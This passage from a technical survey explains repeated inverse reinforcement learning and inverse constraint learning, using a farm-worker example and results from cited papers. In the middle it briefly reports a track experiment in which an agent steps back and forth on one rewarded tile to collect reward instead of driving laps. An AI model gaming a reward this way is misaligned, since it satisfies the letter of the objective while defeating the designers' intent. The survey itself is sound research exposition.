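| 9 | Across | Between 6 and 9 |

The worker's avoidance of the plot is therefore a preference that a large enough saving can outweigh, not an absolute ban, since a worker under a ban would have gone round in the third job too. A single crossing by a worker who acts optimally is enough to refute a ban, but refusals can never establish one, because a worker who has turned down savings of up to 100 steps might still cross to save 200. Amin and colleagues keep θ between −1 and 1, which excludes the infinite penalty that an absolute ban would need. Other methods, designed for hard constraints, drop that assumption.

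The manager can narrow the range by testing its midpoint, 7.5, for instance with a shortcut that saves 7 steps and carries a bonus of half a unit. If the worker declines the shortcut, the penalty is between 7.5 and 9. If the worker takes it, the penalty is between 6 and 7.5. This is a binary search, so each job halves the remaining range.

The algorithm that Amin and colleagues give runs this search for every state at once:

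1. Build an environment in which each state offers two actions: stay there for ever, or move to the reference state, which nobody can leave.
2. For each state s, take the middle of the range in which θ(s) may lie, and set the task reward R(s) to minus that value. The reference state has a total reward of zero.
3. Watch what the person does from each state. If they stay in s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, so θ(s) lies in the upper half of its range. If they leave, it lies in the lower half.
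4. Keep the correct half for each state and set a new task.

Each θ(s) starts between −1 and 1, so after k tasks the midpoint of the remaining range is within 2⁻ᵏ of the true value. Seven tasks bring the error below 0.01. The method needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ to accuracy ε, regardless of the number of states, because each demonstration halves the remaining range for every state.

This speed requires control over the environment. Nobody can rearrange a farm so that every spot is either a permanent home or one step from the same exit, and few employers can set a separate bonus for every place a worker might stand.

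### When the tasks come from outside

A learner usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues model this by letting nature choose them, and their proofs allow the choice to be adversarial. For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's value under θ + R is within ε of the best available, the person accepts it. Otherwise, the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done. The person never has to explain θ or say how bad the proposal was.

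To describe the algorithm, let x be a list of how much time a policy spends in each state, so that the policy is worth (θ + R)·x. The list can instead record features, such as time spent on a neighbour's land, and then the difficulty depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Call that number d. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains every θ still considered possible.
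2. Take its centre, m, as the current guess, and propose the policy x that is best for m + R.
3. If the person accepts, change nothing.
4. If the person objects and demonstrates x*, discard the half of the ellipsoid in which θ could not lie.
5. Draw the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half, and use it for the next task.

Two inequalities show which half to discard. The person objected, so (θ + R)·(x* − x) is greater than ε. The agent thought its own proposal was the best, so (m + R)·(x* − x) is at most zero. Subtracting one from the other gives

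(θ − m)·(x* − x) > ε.

R drops out, and the remaining condition requires only that θ lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin.

Each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which for ten features is a reduction of at least about 4%. The cuts never remove the true θ or a small region around it, so they have to stop. This limits the number of mistakes to 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε), or O(d² log(d/ε)). With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes in the worst case. Amin and colleagues also prove that a hostile choice of tasks can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε), so some dependence on d is unavoidable.

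The limit is on the number of mistakes, not the number of tasks. Suppose every job on the farm offers a shortcut that saves 2 steps. After at most one correction, the agent goes round, the worker approves, and the algorithm makes no further cuts. After a thousand approvals, the agent still knows only that the penalty is at least 2. If the next job offers a shortcut that saves 30 steps, the agent may well choose wrongly. Similar tasks teach it nothing new because they test the same difference between x* and x, which the agent already judges correctly.

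Amin and colleagues show that the agent can be sure of θ only when no possible task would cause it to make another mistake. The agent cannot bring this about while someone else chooses the tasks.

Real demonstrations are also less complete than the list x. When each demonstration is a single run, Amin and colleagues have the person take over from the state where the agent went wrong, because a person starting from the beginning might never reach it. The agent then averages a batch of corrections before each cut, which raises the limit on mistakes by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

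Mathematicians have recently made fast progress on a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, a learner recommends one option from a menu and then sees which option an expert takes. The expert always chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of attributes, using the same hidden weights. The learner is scored on its total shortfall, the sum of how much worse each recommendation was than the expert's choice. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning fits this form if each option has one extra attribute, the task reward it earns, with a weight of 1.

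*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method whose total shortfall after T rounds grows like d ln T. It also covers experts who are sometimes suboptimal, which adds a term that grows with the square root of the expert's own accumulated errors. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the total below a fixed multiple of d, however many rounds there are. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers the total to the order of √d, but its method isn't known to run in polynomial time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieves the same order in polynomial time.

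No method can improve on √d by more than a constant factor, because an adversary can use each of d rounds to ask about an attribute that has never come up before. Sakaue points out that a finite total still allows infinitely many mistakes. If the total is at most B, at most B/ε recommendations can fall short by more than ε, but smaller errors may continue forever.

These results also don't require a perfect demonstrator. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the expert only has to do at least as well as the learner's recommendation, by the expert's own standards. A worker who sometimes takes a slightly longer route would still be a usable teacher. The shortcut table is more sensitive to mistakes, since one absent-minded crossing would set a false upper limit on the penalty.

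### A shared reward for a robot arm

The theorems assume a short list of states or features. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tried the same split with neural networks on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for one robot arm. They gave the learner the reward for each task, such as closing a drawer, and had it infer a "common-sense reward" for how the arm should move in every task. The hidden preference was for a particular gripper speed in one set of experiments and a particular overall size of motor commands in another.

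Their method adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's movements from the learner's. Each task has its own policy, π, but all the discriminators share one network, f, which stands for the common-sense reward. The estimated probability that a movement came from the expert is

D = exp(f + R) / (exp(f + R) + π).

Training alternates between adjusting f so that D separates expert from learner, and adjusting each policy to earn more of R + f. R is already in the formula, so f only has to account for what the task reward doesn't explain. Because every task uses the same f, a quirk that helps D recognise the expert in one task tends to hurt in the others. At the start, f is random and interferes with learning the task, so Glazer and colleagues increased its weight as the policy earned more task reward.

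They then discarded the policies and trained a new agent from scratch on R + f. This is a harder test than checking whether the original policies imitate the expert, and it is the relevant one for an agent that has to keep its constraints when it moves to a new task.

| Demonstrations used to learn f | Where the new agent worked | Result for speed |
|---|---|---|
| One target of one task | The same task and target | Did not acquire the expert's speed |
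| Five targets of one task | New targets of that task | 82–93% of the target speed |
| Five targets of one task | Four other tasks | 20–50% of the target speed |
| Six tasks with five targets each | An unseen task | Speed 0.69, against 0.81 for the expert |

In the experiment with one target, the policy trained alongside f moved at the right speed, but f itself was nearly useless. Its correlation with the true common-sense reward was only 0.18. With five targets from the reach-wall task, the new agent moved at 0.93 times the target speed on reach-wall but at only 0.25 to 0.43 times the target speed on the four other tasks. In the final experiment, an agent trained on the task reward alone moved at 0.32 against a target of 0.8, a ratio of 0.40. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the reward learned on reach-wall barely transferred to the other tasks.

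That failure occurred even though the hidden preference concerned only how fast the gripper moved. The network could have learned a rule about speed alone, but training on demonstrations from one task did not favor that rule over one that also depended on the details of reach-wall.

With six training tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88 on an unseen task, and the agent completed that task 98.9% of the time. The results for the size of motor commands were similar, at 2.75 with the split reward, 2.95 for the expert and 1.57 for an agent with only the task reward. Glazer and colleagues also tried learning one combined reward per task instead of splitting it. That agent moved at 0.11 and succeeded 67.5% of the time, even though it had seen demonstrations of the test task.

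More data cannot explain the improvement from one target to five, because the number of demonstrations fell from 60,000 to 50,000. It may explain part of the improvement from one task to six, since each of the thirty experts in the last experiment added 10,000 demonstrations. The study has only these three levels of variety, so it cannot show how many tasks would have been enough.

Glazer and colleagues also designed the experiment to meet the theory's assumptions. They defined the expert's reward as a task part plus a common-sense part, and gave the learner the exact task part.

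### When the learner does not know the task reward

Glazer and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that task rewards are fairly easy to write. A camera can detect whether a household robot has taken out the rubbish, while a full account of how to behave in a house would be very long. This argument is reasonable for an agent that receives its tasks from a designer, but less so for one that watches people, who seldom write down their reasons for doing a job.

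If R is unknown, the split is no longer determined. For any function h of the state,

θ + R = (θ + h) + (R − h).

If the learner adds any term h to the shared part of the reward and subtracts it from the task-specific part of every task, each total stays the same, and so does the behaviour. For example, a standing penalty of 7 for crossing a plot produces the same choices as a series of jobs that each happen to include that penalty. More tasks do not help, because the same shift is possible in all of them. To separate the two parts, the learner needs some assumption about what task rewards can look like.

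Smaller errors about R distort the answer without making it arbitrary. If each step really costs the worker 2 units, the three shortcut choices put the penalty between 12 and 18. If a step costs 1 unit on most days but 3 on the last day, because rain is coming, the saving of 9 steps was worth 27 and the penalty could be anything from 6 to 27. The ellipsoid algorithm is also vulnerable. R dropped out of its inequality only because the person and the agent were using the same R. With a mistaken task reward R′, the inequality becomes

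(θ + R − R′ − m)·(x* − x) > ε,

and the agent may discard the half that contains the true θ.

One remedy, described in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), is to let the task reward depend only on predefined, task-relevant features and assign everything else to a residual, which the agent takes to other tasks. People choose those features by hand, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. If the list for the apple job contains distance and deliveries, the residual correctly includes the penalty for crossing. It also includes the penalty for bruised fruit if nobody listed it, and the agent will then protect crates from bruising.

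Another remedy is to assume that the tasks resemble one another without specifying in advance how. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) treats each task's reward as a draw from a common distribution and infers that distribution along with the rewards. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a few shared components, weighted differently for each task, account for all the policies. Its method learns from behaviour alone, without task rewards or a list of reward features.

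Pooling of this kind lets data from one task fill gaps in another. A learner can estimate what a commuter would do at a station they have never used if other commuters with varied enough preferences use it. More exactly, the tasks that visit a state must together cover all the shared components. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from the tasks that contributed most to one component at selected states. Errors along that component grew with the number of deletions, and grew more than when they deleted the same amount of data without targeting that component, so variety again mattered separately from the amount of data.

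They then changed the environment in a simulated recommender system by making each task's favourite genre harder to obtain, which pushed behaviour into states that the task's own demonstrations had rarely covered. For each extra 10 percentage points of time spent in such states, two methods without the shared components lost about 17 points of normalised return. The pooled method's return did not change significantly. Treating all the demonstrations as if they came from one task worked badly because it erased the differences between tasks.

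This is transfer to a changed environment with the same goal, which requires only the total reward of each task. An agent given a new goal has to remove the old R and keep θ, so it needs to know how the total splits into the two. The shared components do not provide that split. A component with the same weight in every task would be a natural candidate for a standing constraint, but the learner could still shift some h between that component and the rest without changing its predictions.

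Even the total reward can be badly wrong if the training environments were too limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two experts who prefer the same one of two states. They act in different environments, but in both, actions barely affect which state comes next. A reward with the opposite sign therefore explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions decide the next state, an agent with that reward keeps leaving the state the experts preferred. The two training environments pass a standard mathematical test for being different enough, but that test assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, the environments have to differ substantially.

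### Patterns that every task shares by accident

Even when R is known, θ can include more than standing constraints, because by construction it collects whatever affects behaviour in all the training tasks and is missing from R. If every job on the farm also includes some unlisted incentive h, the learner will recover θ + h. The theorems about binary search and ellipsoids still hold, but for that sum. The agent then carries h into the next job as if it were a standing constraint.

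The content of the shared part depends on what varied in the data. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) uses almost the same sum for several people who do one task in their own styles. In that case, the shared part is the task goal, and the part that varies is each person's style. If the farm learner had watched ten workers carry apples to the barn, the shared part would have included a reward for bringing things to the barn.

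Suppose the neighbour's plot was also wet in all three shortcut jobs. Let a be the worker's objection to walking on the neighbour's land and w the objection to walking on wet ground. The three choices show that a + w lies between 6 and 9, but not how much of it is a and how much is w. Further jobs across the wet plot would only narrow the range for the sum. Amin and colleagues state that, in general, if some combination of features has the same value whatever the person does, the person's choices reveal nothing about θ along that combination. Here the combination is time on the neighbour's land minus time on wet ground, which is zero on every route.

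One suitable job would separate the two. If the worker crosses a wet field that belongs to nobody to save one step, w is at most 1 and a must be at least 5. If the worker instead goes round that field when crossing would save 6 steps, w is at least 6 and a is at most 3. In that case, the worker would be avoiding the plot mostly because of mud, and an agent with waterproof wheels could ignore most of the reason for avoiding it, though not necessarily all.

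The useful variation depends on the accident. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) warns that pooling demonstrations into one dataset can build accidental correlations into the learned reward. It considers demonstrations that differ in the environment's dynamics, in the starting states or in the experts' preferences. On the farm, variation of these and other kinds would test different explanations for the detour:

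| Possible explanation for avoiding the plot | Variation that would test it |
|---|---|
| The ground is wet | A dry plot, or a wet field with no owner |
| The usual starting point makes the detour convenient | Jobs that start elsewhere |
| This worker has a habit | Another worker |
| Every job so far has paid extra for clean boots | A job without that payment |

Even if the same worker does every job, the learner can find out how much extra effort the worker will accept to keep a habit. If a fallen branch makes the left side of the path one step longer and the worker moves to the right, keeping left was worth no more than one step to the worker. Giving up a regularity so easily is weak evidence that it is only a habit, because people also break minor rules of courtesy when they are in a hurry, and some habits are hard to give up.

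The robot experiments have the same limitation. The thirty experts in Glazer and colleagues' largest experiment had different tasks and targets, but all controlled the same arm and learned with the same algorithm. Any quirk that the arm or algorithm produced in every demonstration could have become part of the common-sense reward, along with the preferred speed. The test would not have revealed this, because the new agent used the same arm and algorithm.

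## Inferring constraints that hold in every task

Repeated inverse reinforcement learning treats the worker's aversion to the neighbour's plot as a penalty and tries to measure it. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) instead tries to identify acts that a rule forbids altogether or allows only up to a fixed limit. In most versions, the learner knows each task's reward and how the environment responds to actions, so it can calculate how much reward a demonstrator could have obtained. If a competent demonstrator keeps passing up a course of action with a higher reward, that action probably breaks a constraint.

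### Profitable acts that the demonstrator avoids

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this inference for single actions. It uses an action's reward advantage, which is the extra reward the demonstrator would earn by taking that action once and then carrying on as before.

| Does the demonstrator take the action? | Reward advantage | Inference |
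|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | The action is allowed |
| No | Positive | The action breaks the constraint |
| No | Zero or negative | There is no reason to forbid it |

In the apple job, crossing the plot would raise the worker's reward from 10 to 14, but the worker doesn't cross it, so the learner infers a prohibition. Suppose there is also a 15-step route along the river, which would yield only 5. The worker never takes it, but a worker with no objection to riverbanks wouldn't take it either, so the learner can't infer a prohibition from this alone.

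The idea of learning a constraint shared by several tasks goes back to Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, who compare whole routes. For each demonstration, their algorithm samples cheaper routes with the same start and end. If the demonstrator was optimal, every cheaper route must break an unknown constraint somewhere. The algorithm divides the space into cells and looks for a value O for each cell, 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, such that:

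- the values along every demonstrated route add up to 0;
- the values along every cheaper route add up to at least 1.

Suppose the worker's direct route crosses a verge, the plot and a footbridge. The apple job shows that

O(verge) + O(plot) + O(footbridge) ≥ 1,

so at least one of them is off limits. If the crate job then takes the worker over the verge and the footbridge, both of those values are 0 and O(plot) must be 1. The second job identifies the plot without measuring how strongly the worker objects to crossing it.

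The method can also allow for imperfect demonstrators. If the worker's routes may be up to 25% longer than necessary, a 10-step detour shows only that routes of fewer than 8 steps are unsafe, which still includes the 6-step crossing.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build on a method by Scobee and Sastry (2019) that turns the inference into a question of probability. A route that breaks a constraint has probability zero. Any other route τ has probability

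P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z,

where r(τ) is the route's reward, β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good routes, and Z is the sum of exp(β r) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route removes it from Z, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The algorithm starts with no constraints and keeps adding the one that most increases the probability of the demonstrations. With β = 1 and the three routes above, the results are:

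| Constraints | Probability of going round the plot |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| No crossing the plot | 99.3% |
| No crossing the plot and no walking by the river | 100% |

The first constraint makes the worker's behaviour 55 times more probable. The second raises that probability by less than one percentage point. Forbidding a route that the worker never used cannot make the worker's own route less probable, so the algorithm needs a threshold to stop it from forbidding every other route.

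Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checks possible constraints one at a time, which is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. Anwar and colleagues instead trained a neural network to give each state and action a value near 1 if it is allowed and near 0 if it is not. Training alternates between teaching an agent to earn reward under the current constraint and updating the network, which moves the values towards 1 for what the demonstrator does and towards 0 for what only the agent does. An extra term pushes the values towards allowing as much as possible.

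They then tested whether a learned constraint would work for other robots. The demonstrator was a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which earned reward for distance from its starting point but was not allowed to go more than 3 units backwards. Going backwards was easier than going forwards, so the constraint ruled out the easier way to earn reward. The researchers applied the learned constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a small Point robot whose task was to move in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance. Agents that used constraints from two comparison methods also avoided violations, but they earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, which suggests that those methods' constraints were too restrictive.

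The success with the Point robot depended on the researchers' choice to retrain the network on position alone. They left out the other measurements because those were specific to Ant. The learner therefore did not have to discover that the constraint concerned position.

Another of their experiments shows a weakness of the inference. An agent on a rectangular track gets a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a golden tile. The designers want it to drive round the track, but it gets more reward by stepping back and forth on one tile. After seeing demonstrations of proper laps, the agent stopped doing this. That helps in the lap task, but the fault was in that task's reward, and stepping backwards might be acceptable in another task. ICL attributes every gap between the demonstrations and the stated reward to a constraint, even when the gap comes from a badly written reward.

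### One constraint and many policies

Varied tasks are the main remedy for forbidding too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give a general method for using them. It starts from the ordinary problem of acting under a known constraint:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ.

J(π, r) is the total reward that policy π earns on average in one run. J(π, c) is its total cost, for example the number of times it crosses the plot, and δ is the budget for that cost. Algorithms usually solve this by putting a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The combined formula is the Lagrangian:

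min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: −J(π, r) + λ(J(π, c) − δ).

The agent trains on the reward r − λc. If it goes over budget, the algorithm raises λ, and if it stays under, the algorithm lowers λ, though never below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J(π, c) − δ)),

where η sets the size of each adjustment.

When c is unknown, Kim and colleagues treat the search for it as a game. Each task i has its own policy πᵢ, which tries to earn reward within the constraint. A single opponent, the constraint player, picks one c for all the tasks and tries to make the policies look as costly as possible compared with the demonstrators. With Eᵢ for the demonstrator's policy in task i, the game is

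max over c, min over all πᵢ, max over all λᵢ ≥ 0: Σᵢ [J(Eᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc)].

The algorithm plays it as follows:

1. Rule out every candidate constraint that some demonstrator breaks, and start with any of the others.
2. For each task, train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, with a separate λᵢ for that task.
3. Pool the behaviour from all the tasks. Choose a new constraint that assigns high cost to what the policies do and low cost to what the demonstrators do, with an extra term that prevents wild swings between rounds.
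4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

On the farm, an early constraint might allow everything. The policy for the apple job then crosses the plot, which the worker avoids, so the next constraint penalizes crossing it. If the policy finds another shortcut that increases its reward but that the worker avoids, the constraint is extended to penalize that too.

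With only one task, the same process can forbid too much. Training methods often reward a policy for keeping some randomness, so the policy occasionally wanders everywhere it can reach. The constraint player can then increase the difference between policy and demonstrator by penalizing every place the demonstrator did not visit. After the apple job alone, those places might include the riverbank, the orchard and the back door of the barn. An agent that applied this constraint to the crate job might have no permitted route.

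A second job helps because if a demonstrator visits a place once, that place is allowed in every job. Suppose each job takes workers over a random fifth of the farm's permitted ground. After one job, 80% of that ground is unvisited. After ten jobs, about 11% is, and after twenty, about 1%.

However, visits can only show that ground is allowed. To learn that the plot is forbidden, the learner needs jobs in which crossing it would help. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots from spoken or written instructions, includes both kinds of evidence in its data. For each example task, avoiding the unsafe region changes the best path in half of the demonstrations it collects. Demonstrations collected for other purposes may contain little of either kind. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) gives this as one reason existing methods can need so many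 demonstrations, and proposes an algorithm that seeks informative ones.

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on one task at a time, with an Ant robot and 20 demonstrated runs. In one test the robot had a speed limit of 0.75, and in another it had to stay on one side of a line. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006 and the error in the position constraint rounded to zero. An adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method was off by 0.246 on speed and 0.311 on position. This isn't quite a fair test of Chou and colleagues' original method, because Kim and colleagues replaced its search over routes with a search over policies, which is more practical for runs of over a thousand steps. They also limited the learner to simple functions of speed or position, which made the constraints much easier to recover.

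In the multi-task test, an Ant had to cross a maze to reach one of ten goals from either of two starting points. It could walk through the walls, but each step through one cost 1 unit. The researchers tried several ways of using the demonstrations:

| Training data | Learned constraint |
|---|---|
| One task | False walls that would block more than half the tasks |
| Ten tasks, with ten separate networks and their outputs averaged | No reasonable map |
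| Ten tasks, with ten separate networks and the highest cost taken | No reasonable map |
| Ten tasks, with one shared network | Approximately the real walls |

Combining ten trained networks probably fails because each has already learned to assign a high cost to areas that only the other tasks use. When the researchers took the highest cost, one network's mistake was enough to block an area. When they averaged the costs, nine of the networks might have assigned a high cost to a corridor used in only one task. Training one network on all the data lets the demonstration from that task influence the costs before these mistakes form.

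The shared constraint matched the demonstrators' reward and violations after one round, well before it had recovered the walls. But all ten evaluation goals also appeared in the demonstrations, so the experiment did not test the constraint on a new goal. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) later used the method to train functions that help keep a robot's controller within safe states.

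### How much variety would be enough

Kim and colleagues prove that enough demonstrations can determine the constraint exactly, though the conditions are severe. Let ρ be a list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so that its total cost is c·ρ. With the budget set to zero, a demonstrator who uses the whole budget has c·ρ = 0. Two such demonstrators give

c·(ρ₁ − ρ₂) = 0,

which means that c is perpendicular to the difference between their behaviour. Each new demonstrator can rule out another direction. The lemma requires as many distinct, optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must press against the constraint, in the sense that the expert would earn more without it, and none may be a mixture of the others. Then only one direction is left, and the learner knows c up to its scale.

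For a 10 by 10 grid with four possible moves, that means 400 experts. A worker whose best route never goes near the plot does not count towards the total, no matter how many trips they make.

Kim and colleagues argue that an agent does not need exact recovery, because it only has to be right about places its tasks might take it. They also prove that when tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, an agent that learns from enough of them will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

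The number of jobs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. A bad candidate that would rule out the demonstrator's own behaviour in at least 5% of jobs remains consistent with K random jobs with probability at most 0.95^K. With 1,000 such candidates, the chance that any of them remains is at most 1,000 × 0.95^K, which falls below 5% after 194 jobs. With a million candidates, 328 jobs are enough.

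The guarantee holds only on average, so an agent may still behave badly in a rare job. It also doesn't cover jobs from outside the distribution. If no demonstrator ever had a reason to cross the plot, a learner could satisfy the theorem without knowing that crossing is wrong, and it would then cross in the first job that made crossing worthwhile.

### Why a shared penalty is not enough

Learning one penalty and subtracting it from the reward of every task would be simpler, but the penalty can be too small for some tasks. A penalty of 3 stops a shortcut that saves 2 steps but not one that saves 6. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping c the same across tasks and letting the multiplier λ vary. Suppose c is 1 for each crossing, the budget is zero, and λ starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the policy crosses. λ stops rising at 3 in the task with the 2-step shortcut and at 7 in the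 task with the 6-step shortcut. The prohibition is the same in both tasks, but enforcing it in the second requires a larger multiplier.

A single penalty of 7 would also cover both jobs, and a penalty of a million would cover almost any job on a farm. For an absolute ban, the difference matters mainly because a learner that has seen only small temptations may choose too small a penalty. For a constraint with a budget, there may be no single penalty that works.

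Suppose the neighbour allows crossing on one trip in four, on average. In both jobs, the worker does best by using the whole allowance. In the job where the shortcut saves 2 steps, a penalty below 2 makes it best to cross every time, and a penalty above 2 makes it best never to cross. Only a penalty of exactly 2 makes crossing on one trip in four as good as any other choice. In the job where the shortcut saves 6 steps, the penalty has to be exactly 6, so no single penalty explains the worker's behaviour in both jobs.

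Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) that such cases exist even when the learner knows each task's reward. They also prove that a penalty can be unsafe in a single task. With a penalty of exactly 2, an agent has no reason to stop at 25%, because crossing on every trip is just as good. Kim and colleagues point out that the first result does not apply to their method, which scales the constraint separately for each task.

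In Yue and colleagues' example, an unsafe route earns a reward of 2, a safe one earns 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe one. A learner could explain this choice with a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe route. In a new environment where the unsafe route earns 2.5 and the safe one earns 0.5, the unsafe route is worth 1 after the penalty, so the agent takes it. A learner that had recorded the unsafe route as forbidden would still take the safe one.

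They compared the two approaches in four grid worlds. The reward for reaching the target was 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new environments, where the agent also moved at random more often. Agents with learned penalties became unsafe in the new environments, whereas the costs of agents with learned constraints fell to zero. The penalties were quicker to learn. Leaving other constants aside, the theoretical limit on the number of samples is higher for constraints by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 100.

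Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps an agent out of any region where the old and new constraints overlap. The proof doesn't extend to constraints with a budget, where a new environment can change how quickly costs add up. Even so, a learned cost is less sensitive to changes in reward than a penalty is.

At first sight, this conflicts with a theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a constrained problem has exactly the same solution as an unconstrained problem with the reward

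r − Ψξ*,

where Ψ contains the constraint costs and ξ* the multipliers. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and that the objective includes a term, such as a bonus for randomness, that leaves only one best policy.

With a standard bonus for randomness, a penalty of 3.1 produces the 25% crossing rate in the first job, but the second job needs a penalty of 7.1. If the agent keeps the 3.1 penalty in the second job, it crosses on about 95% of trips. The theorem holds for each task separately because ξ* depends on that task's reward, dynamics and budget, so it does not provide one modified reward that works in every task.

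Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of ICL, in which the learner knows the constraint and must infer the reward. In their example, an agent values one action 2 units more than another but may choose it at most 75% of the time. A learner that ignores this limit infers a difference of only 1.1. If the limit is lifted, the real agent chooses its preferred action 88% of the time, but an agent with the inferred reward still chooses it only 75% of the time.

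They prove that a learned reward remains correct under slightly different dynamics and any constraint budget only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant. Demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee this if the reward may be any function of states and actions. One obstacle is potential shaping, which adds penalties and offsetting rewards that change every policy's total reward by the same amount. For example, it could add a penalty for entering a field and a suitably discounted reward for staying there or leaving it.

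Their remedy is to build the reward from a limited list of features. If Φ contains the features and Ξ contains the shaping schemes and constraint costs, recovery is possible when

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

This means no combination of reward features can imitate a shaping scheme or a constraint. If the farm's task features included "steps on the neighbour's plot", the learner could not tell whether an aversion to the plot came from the task or from the constraint.

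Potential shaping also weakens Kim and colleagues' lemma for tasks with discounting. The function c could include added and subtracted costs that cancel out, leaving every policy's total cost unchanged. Even 400 experts in one environment could not reveal these terms. They would do no harm there, but they might no longer cancel in an environment with different dynamics.

### When the learner does not know the rewards

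Lindner and colleagues use only the fact that the demonstrators behaved safely, so they don't need rewards. Suppose the neighbour's rules limit some weighted sum of the minutes of cart noise and blocked gate per day. One worker causes 10 minutes of noise and 40 of blocked gate, another 40 and 10, and a third 10 and 10. All three are within the rules. Someone who behaved like the first worker on half the days and like the second on the rest would average 25 minutes of each, which must also be within the rules.

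The method treats every such mixture as safe and everything else as unsafe. The safe set is therefore the convex hull of the demonstrations, here a triangle with the three workers at its corners. This triangle excludes 30 minutes of each, which is correct if the true rule is a total of at most 50 minutes, but excludes something harmless if the rule is at most 40 minutes of each. The three workers fit both rules, and Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

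In a driving-simulator test of the method, the learner saw cars turn left and right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned a high reward. With fewer, it sometimes found no acceptable way to drive and stopped before the junction instead, which was safe but earned no reward. Agents with a learned penalty usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances, and they ignored these much more often when the task changed.

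Kim and colleagues object that this method makes an agent replay old behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues' results partly support this objection. In a grid world where the features recorded every visit to every cell, their method did exactly as well on new goals as choosing the best of the demonstrated policies. In the driving test it did much better than choosing the best demonstrated policy, because the features were coarser, so a new manoeuvre could have the same average feature values as a mixture of old ones.

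Coarse features can make an unsafe path look safe. Suppose one worker passes the plot on the left and another on the right, and the learner records only average position. Walking straight through the middle has the same average as a mixture of the two. The safety guarantee excludes this case by requiring the constraint to be a weighted sum of the features, so someone has to choose features that can express the constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), which also doesn't require knowing the agent's goal, found the convex-hull method unsuitable for its test environments.

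Another option is to infer the task reward and the constraint together, as *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* does with hand-picked task features. The method picks the task reward that explains as much of the behaviour as those features allow, then uses the constraint to explain the rest. For each new task, it sets a new multiplier and chooses a cost limit that allows everything seen in the demonstrations.

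In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object without tilting it more than 15 degrees. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials in new conditions, including new objects. A real robot arm trained with the bar also carried a T-shaped object. The chosen features described only the positions of the tray and the goal, so they could not account for tilting. If they had included tilt, the method might have treated the tilt limit as part of the task and lost it when the task changed.

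Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, take on a harder case, in which the demonstrations come from people with different preferences and nobody has labelled who is who. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each demonstration is to come from each type of person.
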